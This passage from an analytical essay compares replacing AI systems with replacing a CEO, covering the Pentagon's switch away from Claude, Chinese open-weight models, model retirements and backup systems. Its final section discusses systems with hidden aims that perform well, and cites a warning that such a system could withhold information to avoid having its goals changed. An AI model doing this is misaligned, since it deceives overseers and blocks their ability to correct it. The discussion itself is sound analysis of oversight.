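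The case suggests that a determined customer can remove a deeply embedded system in months if good alternatives exist. Most customers would not have a presidential order behind them, but most also do not need security clearance for a new supplier. The Pentagon replaced Claude over a dispute about terms, whereas an organization that only suspected a decline in quality would first have to confirm it, and might not be monitoring quality at all.

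### Would removing Chinese models take years?

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They said that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

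The estimate of years comes from an analogy with Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace. In the foreword to their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen write that replacing products derived from an AI model "can take months of work". They think such products are harder to trace than equipment because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into something else.

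IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. So even within one company, the time needed to replace a model depends heavily on how it is used. Airbnb was using Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but heavy use does not by itself make a system hard to replace.

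Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built one of its own models on a Chinese base model. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. Unlike a board, which knows who its CEO is, a company may not know which AI model its suppliers use, and then it cannot plan to replace that model.

Replacement could take six or seven months at a single organization and still take several years across a whole economy. The chairmen's estimate remains speculative, because Huawei's equipment was physical and much of it belonged to small rural carriers with little money to replace it.

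### Why an AI system may be easier to replace than a chief executive

An AI user can often give the same tasks to two systems and compare the results, whereas a board cannot find out how another CEO would have handled last year's decisions. If the current system handles 90 percent of 5,000 past tasks correctly and a possible successor handles 92 percent, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A board learns about its CEO far more slowly. However, a comparison of AI systems depends on which tasks it includes, and past tasks may not resemble future ones.

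Replacing an AI system is also easier to reverse than replacing a CEO. A company can move a tenth of its work to the new system and move it back if the results are poor. A dismissed CEO may refuse to return, or may return with more power. But unless the company has its own copy of the old model's weights, it can switch back only while the developer still offers that model.

AI developers retire models on a schedule, much as a company might set a fixed term for its CEO. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) includes both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These retirements force customers to practice switching, which should keep them from relying too heavily on one version. Customers get less practice at changing developers, since they can move to the same developer's next model.

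An AI system also need not care whether it is replaced, and one that doesn't care has none of a CEO's reasons to want lenient overseers.

### Many users and one developer

Thousands of companies may use the same AI model, whereas a CEO usually runs only one company. If researchers discovered a serious flaw in a widely used model, all of its users might want to switch in the same week. A company that expected to move in a month could find that rival developers lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. A company that planned only for its own switch would miss this problem, just as a board can't learn from its own CEO search what would happen if hundreds of boards searched at once.

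The developer may also have the bargaining power that the system lacks. It sets prices, terms of use and retirement dates, which a dependent customer may have to accept in the short run. A developer, like a CEO, has leverage when it is hard to replace. Anthropic's position was strong while Claude was the only such model on classified networks, and weakened after the Pentagon approved rivals.

The judges who upheld the Pentagon's designation were concerned about this kind of dependence. They cited the possibility that overly constrained models would shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But changing developers does not necessarily remove such constraints. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and then, after a backlash, added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted.

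Open-weight models reduce the developer's leverage, because a customer can keep running a downloaded copy whatever the developer does. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. They might still depend on those developers for better versions later.

### Keeping a replacement available

Succession plans seem to make it easier to fire a CEO. An AI user could prepare in a similar way by keeping a second system that has passed the user's security reviews, giving it some real work, and regularly comparing it with the first. The House chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would help users find models they might need to replace.

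Running two systems costs money, and the second will often look unnecessary while the first performs well. Competition could discourage this spending in the way Kulveit and colleagues expect. A second system is probably worth the money where a failure would be serious and switching would take months, but not for a tool the user could replace in an afternoon.

### Uncertain ability and hidden aims

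These precautions mainly address a system that turns out to be less capable than its users believed. The corporate models are also about uncertainty over ability, which gradually shrinks as results come in.

Results may reveal much less about a system's aims than about its ability. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a system has aims its users would reject, and that such a system would do everyday tasks just as well as any other. After 10,000 good results, users would know a great deal about its ability, but the chance that it had those aims would still be 1 percent. Users who treated the record as evidence of good aims and checked less would be making a mistake that does not arise in Hermalin's model.

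A system with such aims might also have a reason to avoid replacement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system that expects its designers to change its goals could withhold information to keep its current ones. They present this as a possibility for systems more advanced than those of 2018. AISI states that developers still cannot guarantee their systems will behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes do not. These incidents do not establish that any system has lasting hidden aims, because an unintended action can come from a simple error.

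Research on CEOs offers little help in estimating how often a good record hides misconduct that nobody has discovered. The closest evidence is Jenter and Lewellen's tentative finding that boards may forgive misconduct when performance is very high, but that concerns misconduct the board knows about.
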